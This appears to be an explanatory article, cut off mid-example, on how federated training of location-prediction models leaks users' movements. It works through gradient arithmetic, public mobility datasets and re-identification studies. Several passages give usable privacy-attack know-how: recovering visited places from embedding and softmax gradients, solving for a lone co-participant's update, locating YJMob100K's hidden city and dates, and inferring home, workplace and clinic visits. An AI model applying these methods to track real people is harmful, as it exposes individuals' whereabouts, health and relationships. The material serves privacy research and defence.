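# What Location Data Reveals Through Federated Training: Privacy Risks in Place Recommendation and Mobility Models

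## How phones train a shared location model, and who sees the updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many people's records without collecting those records in one place. Each person's phone computes how the model should change to fit the data it holds, and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them with everyone else's. Google researchers introduced the method around 2016. Location histories are an obvious candidate for it because they show where people live and work and which doctors they visit. But each phone computes its changes from its owner's movements, and the finished model combines these changes, so both the changes and the model can reveal where individual people have been.

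These models do one of two related jobs, place recommendation or next-location prediction. Place recommendation suggests named locations, such as cafés, museums or clinics, that a user may want to visit. Researchers call each location a point of interest, or POI, and much of their data consists of check-ins, which are records that a user was at a given place at a given time. *A Survey on Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this general task from recommending the immediate next stop on a user's current trajectory, meaning the user's locations in time order. Next-location prediction forecasts where a user will go next, which may be expressed as a named place, a square on a grid or a pair of coordinates. *PMF* (Feng, Rong and colleagues, 2020), which describes an early federated system for this task, mentions ride-hailing platforms that want to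 anticipate demand across a city. Google lists traffic predictions for daily commutes and locally relevant search results among its uses of location information.

Ines is an invented user in an invented city of 3,000 numbered places. She lives at place 212 and works at place 1540, four kilometres to the east. On Tuesday afternoons she attends a clinic, place 2871, one kilometre north of her office. Her trajectory for a Tuesday is 212, 1540, 2871, 212. Given the first two numbers and the time of the week, a good next-location model ranks 2871 near the top.

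Researchers score such rankings by top-k accuracy, also called hit ratio:

Acc@k = (test cases in which the true next place is among the model's k highest-ranked places) ÷ (all test cases)

If the model ranks Ines's clinic fourth, that case is a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 5.

A model trained only on data from Ines's phone might predict her commute, but it would have no basis for suggesting places she has not already been. This is why operators want data from many users, and Feng and colleagues measured the benefit. In ten months of Foursquare check-ins from Tokyo, with an average of 234 records per user, the best model that used only one person's history reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.164. The best model trained on everyone's pooled records reached 0.232, and the best federated version reached 0.213. Pooling brought a smaller relative improvement where each person had more records. On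 GPS data from Beijing, with about 3,000 records per user in a single month, the best personal model scored 0.623 and the best pooled one scored 0.718.

An accuracy of 0.213 is far better than chance. Feng and colleagues had merged Tokyo into 3,021 grid squares, so a random guess would be right about once in 3,000 tries. Scores also depend heavily on how a study draws up its list of places and selects its users. *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?* (Soni, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) reports federated top-1 accuracies of 12.55% on data from the check-in service Gowalla and 8.71% on Foursquare, and presents both as the state of the art. The Foursquare figure is well under half the 2020 one, but this is little evidence of progress or decline, because accuracies can be meaningfully compared only within one experiment.

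### One round of training

The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each chosen phone trains the model on its own records, which shifts the weights a little.
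3. Each phone sends the result back. This message is the update.
4. The server averages the updates into a new model and begins again.

The average gives more influence to phones with more data. Write wₖ for the weights that phone k returns, nₖ for the number of training examples on that phone, and n for the total across the participating phones. The new model w′ is then

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Suppose Ines's phone holds 60 examples and two others hold 30 and 10. For one weight, the three phones return 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37. In this plain form, the server needs the counts as well as the weights, so whoever runs it can also see how much location history each participant has.

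Step 2 comes in two versions. In FedSGD the phone takes a single training step. It computes the gradient gₖ, the list of numbers saying how each weight should change to reduce the model's error on the phone's data, and the server applies the averaged gradient to the old model w:

w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The phone could instead take the step itself and return the updated weights, wₖ = w − η·gₖ. The server could still recover the gradient as (w − wₖ) / η, because it already has w and η.

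In FedAvg the phone takes several training steps before it sends an update. It splits its nₖ examples into batches of size B and goes through all of them E times, which makes E × nₖ / B steps. With 60 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, Ines's phone takes 30 steps. The server can still subtract the old weights from the new, but the difference now blends 30 gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. McMahan and colleagues devised FedAvg to reduce communication, since phones typically take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD-style training. *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review by Google researchers (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), describes FedAvg and its variants as among the most popular algorithms in practice. Experiments that give the attacker one clean gradient therefore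 test an easier target than most working systems would offer.

Extra local steps reduce accuracy for location models in particular, because people's movements overlap so little. A phone that has only ever been in the north of a city pulls the model towards the north. *FedGeo* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on traces from ten customers of the Korean mobile operator SK Telecom. With the same neural network, top-1 accuracy was 10.71% on pooled data and 5.61% under plain FedAvg. The paper's own method raised it to 9.96%, partly by choosing phones with more varied movements more often. To do this, the server needs a measure of how varied each user's movements are, which gives it more information about them.

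McMahan and colleagues wrote that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, but that the strength of the privacy protection "depends on the content of the updates". That content differs considerably between kinds of location model.

### What goes into the model and what leaves the phone

Matrix factorisation, an early approach to place recommendation, takes in a table of who visited what. It gives each user a short list of numbers p and each place a list q of the same length, its place embedding. The predicted interest of a user in a place is the product p·q, obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In the federated arrangement that Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, describe, parameters private to the user can remain on the phone. Ines's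 phone would keep her p, and the server would hand out the table of place embeddings and collect the changes to it. With a squared-error loss of ½(p·q − r)², where r is 1 for a visited place and 0 for an unvisited one, the gradient for one place is

(p·q − r) · p

The private list p therefore leaves the phone, multiplied by the size of the error. A place that plays no part in the phone's training has a gradient of zero, so the nonzero gradients can reveal which places the user visited. To hide this, many systems mix in a sample of places the user never visited. Mi and colleagues report that too many of these decoys slow the system down and spoil its recommendations, while too few expose the user's preferences.

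Sequence models take in place numbers in order, usually with the time attached. PMF, a typical design, turns each place number into an embedding of 64 numbers and each half-hour slot into one of 10. It joins the two and feeds the series into an LSTM, a neural network that carries a running summary from one step to the next, then uses the summary to compute a probability for every candidate place. The phone sends the server the embedding table, the LSTM's weights and the loss it measured in training. The PMF server uses that loss in place of nₖ to weight the average. The phone keeps only a small "personal adaptor", which adjusts the running summary to one user's habits. The embedding table can be very large. Park and colleagues divided their operator's territory into 79,812 squares of about 100 metres and gave each a row of 128 numbers, so the table alone held more than ten million numbers.

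Other models take raw coordinates as input. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict the next point in a trajectory, where each point is a time, a latitude and a longitude. Each client sends the server its gradient. Such a model needs no place table, so no row belongs to Ines's clinic. Instead, her coordinates affect the updates to weights throughout the network. An observer has to work backwards from the sizes of the numbers in the update to the coordinates that would have produced them, rather than look for table rows that changed. Feng and colleagues also tried coordinates as input and found no significant gain in accuracy over place numbers.

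### Training without a central averager

Some designs remove the averaging server, both because a single model for everybody tends to favour popular places and because the whole system goes down if the server fails or is captured. *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two such systems for place recommendation. In the first, DCLR, a server supplies the starting model and works out which users should be neighbours. The devices in each group then send their trained models directly to one another. Every phone must therefore run a model of the same shape, so the model can be no larger than the weakest phone can handle.

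The other system, MAC, avoids that restriction by having phones exchange predictions. Every phone holds the same public reference dataset of anonymous check-in sequences, which covers all the places. Each phone runs its own model on these sequences and sends the predictions to its neighbours, which train their own models to give similar predictions. Ines's phone would send only its predictions of where the strangers in the dataset went next, not its weights or gradients. But the model making those predictions was trained on her location history. Long and colleagues show that a neighbour can use the predictions to train a copy of her model and then examine the copy in place of the original.

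### Who sees what

The arrangements expose different information to different people. Leakage research generally assumes an honest-but-curious server, which Daly and colleagues define as one that follows the protocol but may try to gain insights about users from the data it receives. Its operator can store everything that arrives and analyse it later, but cannot alter the training to extract more, as a malicious operator could.

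| Observer | Training through a central server | Exchange between devices |
|---|---|---|
| The server | The model it sent out and every phone's update, unless secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum) hides the individual ones | The starting model, and whatever it uses to match neighbours |
| Another participant | The averaged model, in each round it joins | Neighbours' whole models (DCLR) or their predictions on the reference dataset (MAC) |
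| Someone who can only query the finished model | Ranked places or probabilities, for any trajectory they care to type in | The same, from whichever device's model they can reach |

The server has the best view in the centralised design, because it can tie an update to a phone and a round. A fellow participant normally gets only averages, and how much an average hides depends on how many phones went into it. Suppose just two phones take part in a FedAvg round, and one of them belongs to a curious user who knows both example counts and receives the next model. That user can solve for the other phone's weights exactly:

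w₂ = (n · w′ − n₁ · w₁) / n₂

With a thousand participants, the same subtraction leaves the combined updates of 999 people. Someone who can only query the finished model sees no updates, so they can learn about individuals only from what the model has retained about them.

### Simulated phones and real ones

Companies run federated learning on a large scale. Daly and colleagues describe systems that reach millions of devices. Their account of Google's applications, which runs to early 2025, includes next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on the company's keyboard, keyword spotting for voice assistants, text selection on Android, suggested replies in Messages and a loosely described improvement to Pixel phones. The account includes no model that predicts or recommends locations. Apple researchers Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) present a case in *Private Federated Learning In Real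 World Application*, but its model selects apps. A company could train a location model this way without disclosing it, but these accounts provide no confirmed product to examine.

The closest confirmed example is a feature of Apple's photo software. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how Apple learns what people photograph at popular spots. If a user has opted in, their phone randomly picks one pair of a place and a photo subject from its library, such as Central Park and "person". It adds noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result can disclose about any one contributor. It then splits the report into two encrypted shares for two separate server components, which publish only totals. The system has produced frequencies for 4.5 million pairs at 1.5 million locations, and Apple has used them to choose cover pictures since iOS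 16. The system only counts pairs, so phones do not train a model of their owners' movements or send gradients.

Park and colleagues came closest to a real federated location model. They installed training software on the phones of 17 consenting SK Telecom customers and ran it for two weeks. The federated model reached a top-1 accuracy of 11.52%, against 20.21% for a centrally trained one, and a top-5 accuracy of 26.33% against 33.91%. The paper describes this as no significant degradation, which understates a loss of more than two-fifths in top-1 accuracy. The trial shows that ordinary phones can do the training, but a trial this small and short is still a long way from a product.

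Almost all the other studies are simulations. Researchers take an existing dataset, assign each user's records to a virtual phone, and run the training rounds on ordinary research computers. Feng and colleagues did this. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) does the same with far better data, two weeks of traces from 53,253 smartphones in a European capital. Those traces came from the mobile operator's network records, and the federated training was a controlled experiment using them. Mi and colleagues complain that research on federated recommendation has stayed with basic tasks, and that neglecting practical scenarios severely limits deployment.

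Simulation shows fairly well what an update contains, because a virtual phone does the same arithmetic as a real one. It is a weaker guide to how well a group would hide one person, because group sizes vary so much. Feng and colleagues averaged 400 simulated phones in each round by default, while Google's production systems combine thousands. The main experiment on SK Telecom's data had ten users, and the server picked two at a time.

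## The mobility datasets and what they reveal about individuals

The simulated phones in these experiments mostly hold records from a handful of public datasets, several more than ten years old. Some datasets contain check-ins, which people posted in social apps to tell friends where they were. Others contain traces, which a phone, GPS logger or taxi recorded automatically.

The best-known check-in data comes from Foursquare users in New York and Tokyo and is available from Dingqi Yang's *foursquare dataset*. *Training Machine Learning Models on Human Spatio-temporal Mobility Data* (Liu, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares several mobility datasets and gives the user counts. Stanford's network research group, SNAP, offers two older collections, *Gowalla* and *Brightkite*, named after the apps they came from. Yong Liu's *Datasets* includes Weeplaces, which comes from a website that displayed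 people's check-in histories.

The most familiar traces come from GeoLife, a Microsoft Research Asia project described in *Geolife GPS trajectory dataset* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues). Two other datasets track taxis. *Taxi Service Trajectory* (Moreira-Matias, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) contains trips by all 442 taxis in Porto, made in the year beginning July 2013 according to *Porto taxi trajectories* (Starace, 2020). *T-Drive trajectory data sample* (Zheng) covers a week of taxi movements in Beijing. YJMob100K, presented in *Metropolitan Scale and Longitudinal Dataset of Anonymized Human Mobility Trajectories* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2023), covers many more people and comes from smartphones.

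Newer datasets record people's movements in more detail. *The NetMob25 Dataset* (Chasse and Kouam, 2025) describes a survey of the Paris region in which 3,337 volunteers aged 16 to 80 carried a GPS device for a week and kept a logbook of their trips. The table compares these datasets with the mobile operator's data that Zanella and colleagues used.

| Dataset | People or vehicles | Records | Period | Spatial precision | Origin |
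|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, New York | 1,083 users | 227,428 check-ins | April 2012 to February 2013 | Coordinates and category of a venue | Researchers' collection of Foursquare check-ins |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 2,293 users | 573,703 check-ins | April 2012 to February 2013 | Coordinates and category of a venue | Researchers' collection of Foursquare check-ins |
| Gowalla | 196,591 users in the friendship network | 6,442,890 check-ins | February 2009 to October 2010 | Coordinates and number of a place | The app's public interface |
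| Brightkite | 58,228 users in the friendship network | 4,491,143 check-ins | April 2008 to October 2010 | Coordinates and number of a place | The app's public interface |
| Weeplaces | 15,799 users | 7,658,368 check-ins | Not stated | One of 971,309 places | Crawl of the website; all check-ins originally from Foursquare |
| GeoLife | 182 users | 17,621 trajectories | April 2007 to August 2012 | GPS, often every few seconds or metres | GPS loggers and phones |
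| Porto taxis | 442 taxis | 1,710,671 trips | July 2013 to June 2014 | GPS every 15 seconds | The city's taxis |
| Beijing taxis (T-Drive) | 10,357 taxis | About 15 million points | One week | GPS | The city's taxis |
| YJMob100K | 100,000 users | 111,535,175 | 75 days, dates withheld | 500-metre squares, half-hour slots | Yahoo Japan app users who consented |
| NetMob25 | 3,337 volunteers | One week of points each | October 2022 to May 2023 | GPS every 2 to 3 seconds | Dedicated trackers and trip logbooks |
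| European operator (not public) | 53,253 phones | At least 120 per phone | 22 July to 4 August 2024 | 500-metre squares | The network's own signalling records |

Two studies that name the same dataset may have used different data. The Stanford version of Gowalla, listed in the table, averages about 33 check-ins per user. Yong Liu's *Datasets* offers a second version with 36,001,959 check-ins by 319,063 users, an average of 113 each. Two Gowalla studies may therefore have given their models very different amounts of history per person.

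Access also varies. *CityBehavEx* (2026), a paper on simulating city life with language models, lists the Paris traces as non-public, although Chasse and Kouam describe a release for a research competition. *CityBehavEx* also says the traces are labelled with trip purpose and means of transport, which most older GPS data lacks. In *Complete Trip*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) use location data that smartphones collected passively. They join separate legs into whole journeys, so a walk to a station and the train ride after it appear as one trip.

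*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of what mobility models memorise, uses YJMob100K and two sets of Chinese mobile network records. One covers 9,481 users and 3,233 base stations in Shanghai. The other covers about 414,000 people in Shenzhen, more than any dataset in the table, but the audit lists only 398,440 trajectories for it. That averages less than one trajectory per person, so a model rarely trains on more than one from the same individual.

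### Announced visits and recorded movements

A check-in records a visit that someone chose to announce. Ines might check in every week at a café near her office, but never at home or at her clinic. A location trace from her phone would include all three. An experiment on check-ins can therefore miss the visits people most want to keep private, and its results may understate what a model trained on phone traces would expose. Check-ins do give an attacker one advantage, because each names the venue, while an attacker with only coordinates has to work out which business in a building the person visited.

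Check-ins are also sparse. The Tokyo users average 250 check-ins each over ten months, or less than one a day. YJMob100K contains about 1,115 half-hour observations per user, roughly 15 a day. A NetMob25 tracker that ran all day would record at least about 30,000 points. According to an earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite, no model could predict at least 27% of Foursquare check-ins, even in theory.

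Some check-ins do not correspond to a visit. The example records on the page for SNAP's *Gowalla* include eight check-ins by one user within four minutes. Two are twelve seconds and about 550 metres apart, which implies a speed of over 160 kilometres an hour. The user was probably tapping through a list of nearby places. An attack that recovers those eight places would count as a success in an experiment, but most of them are weak evidence of where the person went.

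Traces also have gaps. GeoLife spans more than five years, but Liu and colleagues found that three-quarters of its users were active on only 63 days. On more than half of days, the whole group produced fewer than 3,400 points, which one logger recording every second would produce in under an hour. When the researchers looked for a dense stretch of 300 days, they were left with 72 people. Results on GeoLife therefore describe a few dozen volunteers, even when they are based on millions of points.

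A taxi's trace combines the driver's day with the journeys of many strangers. It can be used to test whether an attack recovers coordinates, but it does not contain any passenger's daily routine. The Porto data comes closest to recording one, because each trip booked by phoning the dispatch centre includes a pseudonymous ID for the caller's telephone. Anyone with the data can collect all the trips ordered from one telephone and look for the address where most of them begin. Privacy experiments that treat each taxi as the user do not measure this risk to passengers.

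### What filtering removes

Researchers usually remove rare places and occasional users from a dataset before training, because they give a model little to learn from. Long and colleagues removed every user and every place with fewer than ten interactions. If Ines's clinic had nine check-ins, it would be removed, and her Tuesday record would change from 212, 1540, 2871, 212 to 212, 1540, 212. No attack on the resulting model could reveal the clinic, so researchers would find no leak there, but a production system that kept the clinic might well leak it.

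The rarest places matter because so few people could have made the visit. Long and colleagues make a similar assumption when they test their defence. They pick the "sensitive" places at random but favour less visited ones, because they assume people would rather hide niche places than popular ones. However, they had already filtered out the least visited places before making this selection.

Removing occasional users can make measured privacy risk too high or too low. The remaining users have long histories, which give an attacker more points to match against outside information. The short histories that are removed are harder to match but may be unusual enough for a model to memorise. In a larger Foursquare collection, *foursquare dataset*, the raw version holds 90,048,627 check-ins by 2,733,324 users, and the version for studying friendships keeps 22,809,624 check-ins by 114,324 users.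 The filter removed 96% of the people and raised the average history from 33 check-ins to 200.

According to *foursquare_global*, the Netzschleuder catalogue entry for this collection, Foursquare check-ins were not public, so the researchers took them from public Twitter posts. They kept people with at least one check-in a month and dropped those without social ties in the data. The remaining people regularly used two social networks and posted their locations publicly, so they may differ from other people in how they move and what they want to keep private.

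### Who appears in the data

None of the check-in collections records what phone a person used. Zanella and colleagues show why this matters, using the operator's records of which phone models connect to its network. They sorted the 178 models in their data into three tiers by age, price and speed. High-tier phones made up 48.5% of those in the capital, mid-tier 29.4% and low-tier 22.1%. In a 2022 catalogue of phones across the country, only 16.2% were high-tier and 40.6% were low-tier. A model trained on data from the capital would learn disproportionately from people with expensive phones.

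Those people also move differently. The study measures the variety of a person's day by its entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ · ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of time spent in square j. If Ines spends 14 hours of a Tuesday at home, seven at work and three at the clinic, her entropy is 0.93. Someone who never left home would score zero. The average was 1.742 for owners of high-tier phones and 1.437 for owners of low-tier ones, equivalent to dividing the day evenly among 5.7 and 4.2 squares respectively. Owners of high-tier phones also covered larger areas and averaged 155 data points per trajectory, compared with 99 for owners of low-tier phones.

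An attack's average success on such data mostly reflects the well-recorded group, and the same is true of a model's average prediction error. Operators of federated systems often leave out slow phones because they delay training. When Zanella and colleagues tested this by excluding the low tier, the average prediction error rose only from 737.31 to 737.68 metres, but the study's measure of fairness between tiers worsened by 16%. A privacy study that reports only an average could hide a similar gap.

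The operator's data is selective too. The researchers excluded foreign visitors, rare phone models and anyone who spent more than a fifth of the time outside the metropolitan area. The two weeks of data fall in late July and early August, when many people are on holiday. The researchers could not publish the data, so others cannot repeat the analysis on it.

### How few points single out one person

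Location datasets usually carry user numbers in place of names, which does less to hide people than one might expect. The standard evidence is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record showed the hour and the antenna that handled a call or message. The researchers took a person's trace, drew a few of its points at random, and searched the dataset for other traces that contained the same points. They then calculated

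uniqueness = (traces that no other trace matches on the chosen points) ÷ (all traces tested)

Two points were enough to single out more than half of the people, and four were enough for 95%. Coarsening the data reduced uniqueness slowly, roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about 21%. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015) with three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them.

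A partial leak from a trained model can therefore matter. An attacker who extracts four of Ines's visits could search another dataset for the one trace that contains all four and read the rest of her history there. The server in a federated system may not need this step, since it already knows which account sent each update.

Critics have questioned how broadly such results apply. In a 2016 reply in *Science*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer argued that established anonymisation methods could protect the credit card data, and that the original researchers had tested weak ones. Others pointed out that a person who is unique in a sample may share a pattern with people outside it. This can matter for YJMob100K because Yahoo Japan's location data covers about 5% of the population. Suppose ten other people in the city share a pattern with Ines. The chance that none of them is in a random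 5% sample is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so she would more often than not look unique in the data.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye addressed this objection in *The Risk of Re-identification Remains High Even in Country-Scale Location Datasets* (2021). Using three months of location data, they measured how uniqueness falls as a dataset grows, then extrapolated to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That estimate depends on a fitted model, and the lower bound they could prove was only 22% with four points, but 87% with five. A dataset's size therefore offers weak protection against someone who knows five correct points, though real attackers may have fewer points or get some wrong.

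Yahoo Japan tried to prevent its data from being linked to outside information by hiding the city and the dates. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both. To find the city, they compared the density of records on the 200-by-200 grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They tried eight flips and rotations in case the publisher had changed the grid's orientation. Nagoya matched best, with a correlation close to 1 when they compared the maps in larger blocks. They then shifted the grid in small steps until the fit stopped improving.

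To find the dates, they grouped the 75 days by the shape of their activity. Working days had sharp peaks in the morning and evening, while weekends and holidays had gentler slopes. Five weekdays looked like holidays: days 1, 8, 29, 37 and 50. Between 2015 and 2024, only a start on 15 September 2019 matched all five to Japanese public holidays. Day 37 was an especially good clue because it fell on the Tuesday of the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Their classification also marked day 59, a Wednesday, as non-working, which no holiday in their list explains, but this one error does little to weaken the evidence from the five matches.

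Day 27 provides a further check on the recovered calendar, which dates it to 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. Activity collapsed that day. The storm is a more natural explanation than the data collection problem cited by Yabe and colleagues, particularly because activity fell even further in residential areas.

Mishra and colleagues describe their alignment as accurate to the metre, but this applies to the position of the grid, and the records still place each person only within a 500-metre square. The researchers report that a few observations, regular stops or sensitive venues are still often enough to single out a user. Attaching a name takes outside knowledge, which is much easier to use with a real map and calendar. Yabe and colleagues had forbidden participants in their prediction contest to attempt re-identification. By 2026, *CityBehavEx* listed the data as coming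 from Nagoya.

Coarse squares also protect a sequence of locations less well than a single point. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Learning to Attack*, consider a publisher who replaces each exact grid cell with a larger region. If the region is five cells wide and five high, a guess at the true cell from one observation alone has a 1 in 25 chance of being right. Cui and colleagues built an attack that learns which cells people tend to visit one after another, and uses the earlier and later regions to narrow down each position. On GeoLife, the Porto taxis and a synthetic dataset, it consistently outperformed attacks that treated each region separately. For Ines, the attacker could use the office before the clinic and the journey home after it to rule out many of the 25 cells.

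### Finding home and work

An attacker who wants to know whose trace it is will usually start with where the person sleeps. Zanella and colleagues use a common rule, taking as home the square where a phone spends the most time between midnight and 8 a.m. over the two weeks. A similar rule for weekday office hours finds the workplace. Suppose Ines's phone produces these totals over 14 nights and ten working days:

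| Place | Hours between 00:00 and 08:00 | Weekday hours between 09:00 and 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 96 | 0 |
| 640 | 16 | 0 |
| 1540 | 0 | 70 |
| 2871 | 0 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 6 |

Place 212 accounts for 86% of the night hours, so the rule correctly picks it as her home. Place 1540 accounts for 88% of the office hours, so it is her workplace. Place 640, where she spent two nights, is probably the home of someone she knows. The four hours at place 2871 fall on two Tuesday afternoons, which suggests a regular appointment. The attacker did not need a name, an address or a trained model to infer this.

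Ines's home and workplace together also narrow down who she is. Suppose 400 working people live in the 500-metre square around her home, and 1% of them work in the square around her office. That leaves four people, including Ines. If one person in a hundred is near the clinic on Tuesday afternoons, the expected number of matches among the other three is 0.03. Someone who knew where Ines lived and worked could be fairly sure the trace was hers, and would then learn about the clinic.

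In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge measured the same effect in census data for American workers by counting how many shared the same combination of home and workplace. When both places were identified by census block, roughly a city block in town, the median was one, so the typical worker's combination was unique. The median was 21 for census tracts, which are closer to neighbourhoods, and 34,980 for counties.

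It is easier to find a person's home from GPS tracks than to find their name. Krumm tested both in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), using tracks from 172 volunteers whose addresses were on file. The best method used the last stop of each day before 3 a.m. and located homes with a median error of about 60 metres. Looking up the estimated locations in an online directory correctly named only about 5% of the volunteers. An error of 60 metres can span several houses, and directories are incomplete. The 5% figure applies to an automated search with 2007 tools, and an employer or former partner who already knows the address would not need a directory to identify the person.

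The night-time rule fails for people who work nights or divide their time between two homes. Zanella and colleagues had no addresses to check their results against, and they describe the home squares as approximations. The rule also works poorly for check-ins, because it relies on records from hours when most people are asleep and not checking in. The place where a person checks in most often may be a café or a gym rather than their home.

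### Social ties, health, religion and income

Two people's location traces can together reveal a relationship between them. Crandall, Backstrom and colleagues tested this with location-tagged Flickr photographs in *Inferring Social Ties from Geographic Coincidences* (2010). They divided the world into cells about 80 kilometres across and looked for pairs of users who had taken photographs in the same cell within a day of each other. Pairs who had done so in five different cells had almost a 60% chance of being contacts on Flickr, compared with about 1 in 7,500 for a random pair.

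Such large cells work because two people rarely meet repeatedly in different regions by chance. Within one city, the kind of place matters more. Hundreds of people may be in Ines's office building with her every day, so their presence there shows little about whom she knows. Two nights at place 640 with the same other phone would be much stronger evidence that she knows its owner. The Gowalla and Brightkite collections include friendship networks, so researchers can check such guesses against declared friendships. Cho, Myers and Leskovec used both collections, together with phone records, in *Friendship and Mobility* (2011) and estimated that social relationships explain 10% to 30% of human movement.

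The places people visit can point to sensitive traits. Long and colleagues warn that visits to medical facilities could expose someone's health, but they do not measure how often such inferences would be right. Baron and Musolesi came closer to measuring this in *Where You Go Matters* (2020). They gave 69 people an app that tracked their location for at least two weeks, inferred almost 5,000 personal details from the places they visited, and asked them to judge the results. Participants regarded details about health, religious belief, ethnicity, politics and economic status as private, but minded less about those on social activities.

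One visit to a clinic or a mosque is weak evidence of why someone went there, since they may be making a delivery or accompanying a friend. A routine makes the reason somewhat clearer, because someone who spends two hours at a clinic every Tuesday is more likely to be a patient, and someone who spends forty hours a week there an employee. An attacker could reason the same way about places recovered from a federated update.

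Check-ins can also reveal less obvious traits. In *You Are Where You Go* (2015), Zhong, Yuan and colleagues studied 159,530 users of a social network and trained classifiers on where and when they checked in and what kinds of places they chose. The classifiers could predict gender, age, education and marital status, but all the users had verified accounts, so they may not represent the general public. For privacy research, Yang also publishes the gender and follower counts of Foursquare users in New York and Tokyo. Anonymous user IDs link this data to the users' check-ins, so researchers can test this kind of inference.

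Income is harder to infer from movement alone. Zanella and colleagues matched each phone's estimated home to an official deprivation index for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 inhabitants. Owners of cheaper phones were somewhat more likely to live in deprived areas, and so were people who moved within a smaller range. With more than 50,000 phones, the differences were statistically significant but tiny. At any level of deprivation, the cumulative shares of two phone tiers differed by at most about five percentage points. Differences that small are nearly useless for guessing one person's income. The estimated home is a better clue because it identifies a neighbourhood with published statistics.

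Many of these inferences once required a purpose-built classifier and a labelled map. *Human Mobility Datasets Enriched With Contextual and Social Dimensions* (Pugliese, Lettich and colleagues, 2025) presents an open pipeline that adds stops, nearby places, likely means of transport and weather to raw GPS traces from the mapping project OpenStreetMap. The pipeline also adds social media posts, but a language model generated them, so they are not evidence about the people in the traces.

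Language models can now read such a trace. *MobQA* (August 2025) converts the movements of 69 GeoLife users into plain text and tests whether models can answer questions about them. The models did well at retrieving facts, such as where someone was at a given time, but much worse at explaining what a pattern of movement meant. The questions concern journeys and activities, so the test does not measure how accurately a model can infer religion or illness. Current models are also considerably more capable than those tested.

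## Identifying visited places from shared place embeddings

When a phone sends back its copy of the place embeddings, the server can compare each row with the one it sent out, in the simplest case just by subtracting one from the other. The rows that changed, and the directions they moved, can show where the phone's owner has been.

### Rows that change

Only places in the phone's training data get a nonzero gradient, because a model that takes in a place number looks up the row for that place and uses none of the others. If xⱼ is 1 for the place that went in and 0 for every other place, and v is the row that the model looked up, then

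gradient for row j = xⱼ · (∂loss / ∂v)

Suppose the table holds only five places, with two numbers in each row. Ines's phone trains a next-location model on her Tuesday, which runs 212, 1540, 2871, 212. The first three places go in as inputs, and the phone might return these gradients:

| Place | What it is | Gradient for its row |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Ines's home | (0.12, −0.05) |
| 640 | A friend's home | (0, 0) |
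| 905 | A gym | (0, 0) |
| 1540 | Ines's office | (−0.03, 0.08) |
| 2871 | A clinic | (0.07, 0.02) |

The server can read off 212, 1540 and 2871. The operator numbered the places, so it knows that 2871 is a clinic.

Extra local training does little to hide this list. A place that appeared in none of the batches has a gradient of zero at every step, so its row comes back unchanged. Some systems shrink every weight slightly at each step as a form of regularisation. This changes all the rows, but a server that knows the settings can calculate the shrinkage and remove it. The server gets the set of all places in the phone's training data, without their order.

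Such lists tend to be short. In one film-rating dataset with 27,278 films, described in *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025), nearly 90% of users had rated 300 films or fewer, so about 99% of the rows in a typical update would be zeros. To save mobile bandwidth, a phone that had visited 50 squares in Park and colleagues' model could send 6,400 numbers instead of the whole table, but it would also have to identify the 50 rows they belong to. Mai and colleagues point out that earlier bandwidth-saving schemes reveal these row numbers or narrow them down considerably, and they propose a cryptographic protocol to avoid this.

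### The next place

The output end of a next-location model leaks in a different way. The model gives every place a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, using a function called softmax. With the usual loss for this task, the gradient for a place's score is

pⱼ − 1 for the place the user actually went to next, and pⱼ for every other place

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave place j. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true next place has a negative gradient. Suppose Ines is at her office and the model gives her home a probability of 0.50, her friend's home 0.05, the office 0.10, the gym 0.15 and the clinic 0.20. She goes to the clinic. The gradients are 0.50, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and −0.80, and the minus sign identifies the clinic.

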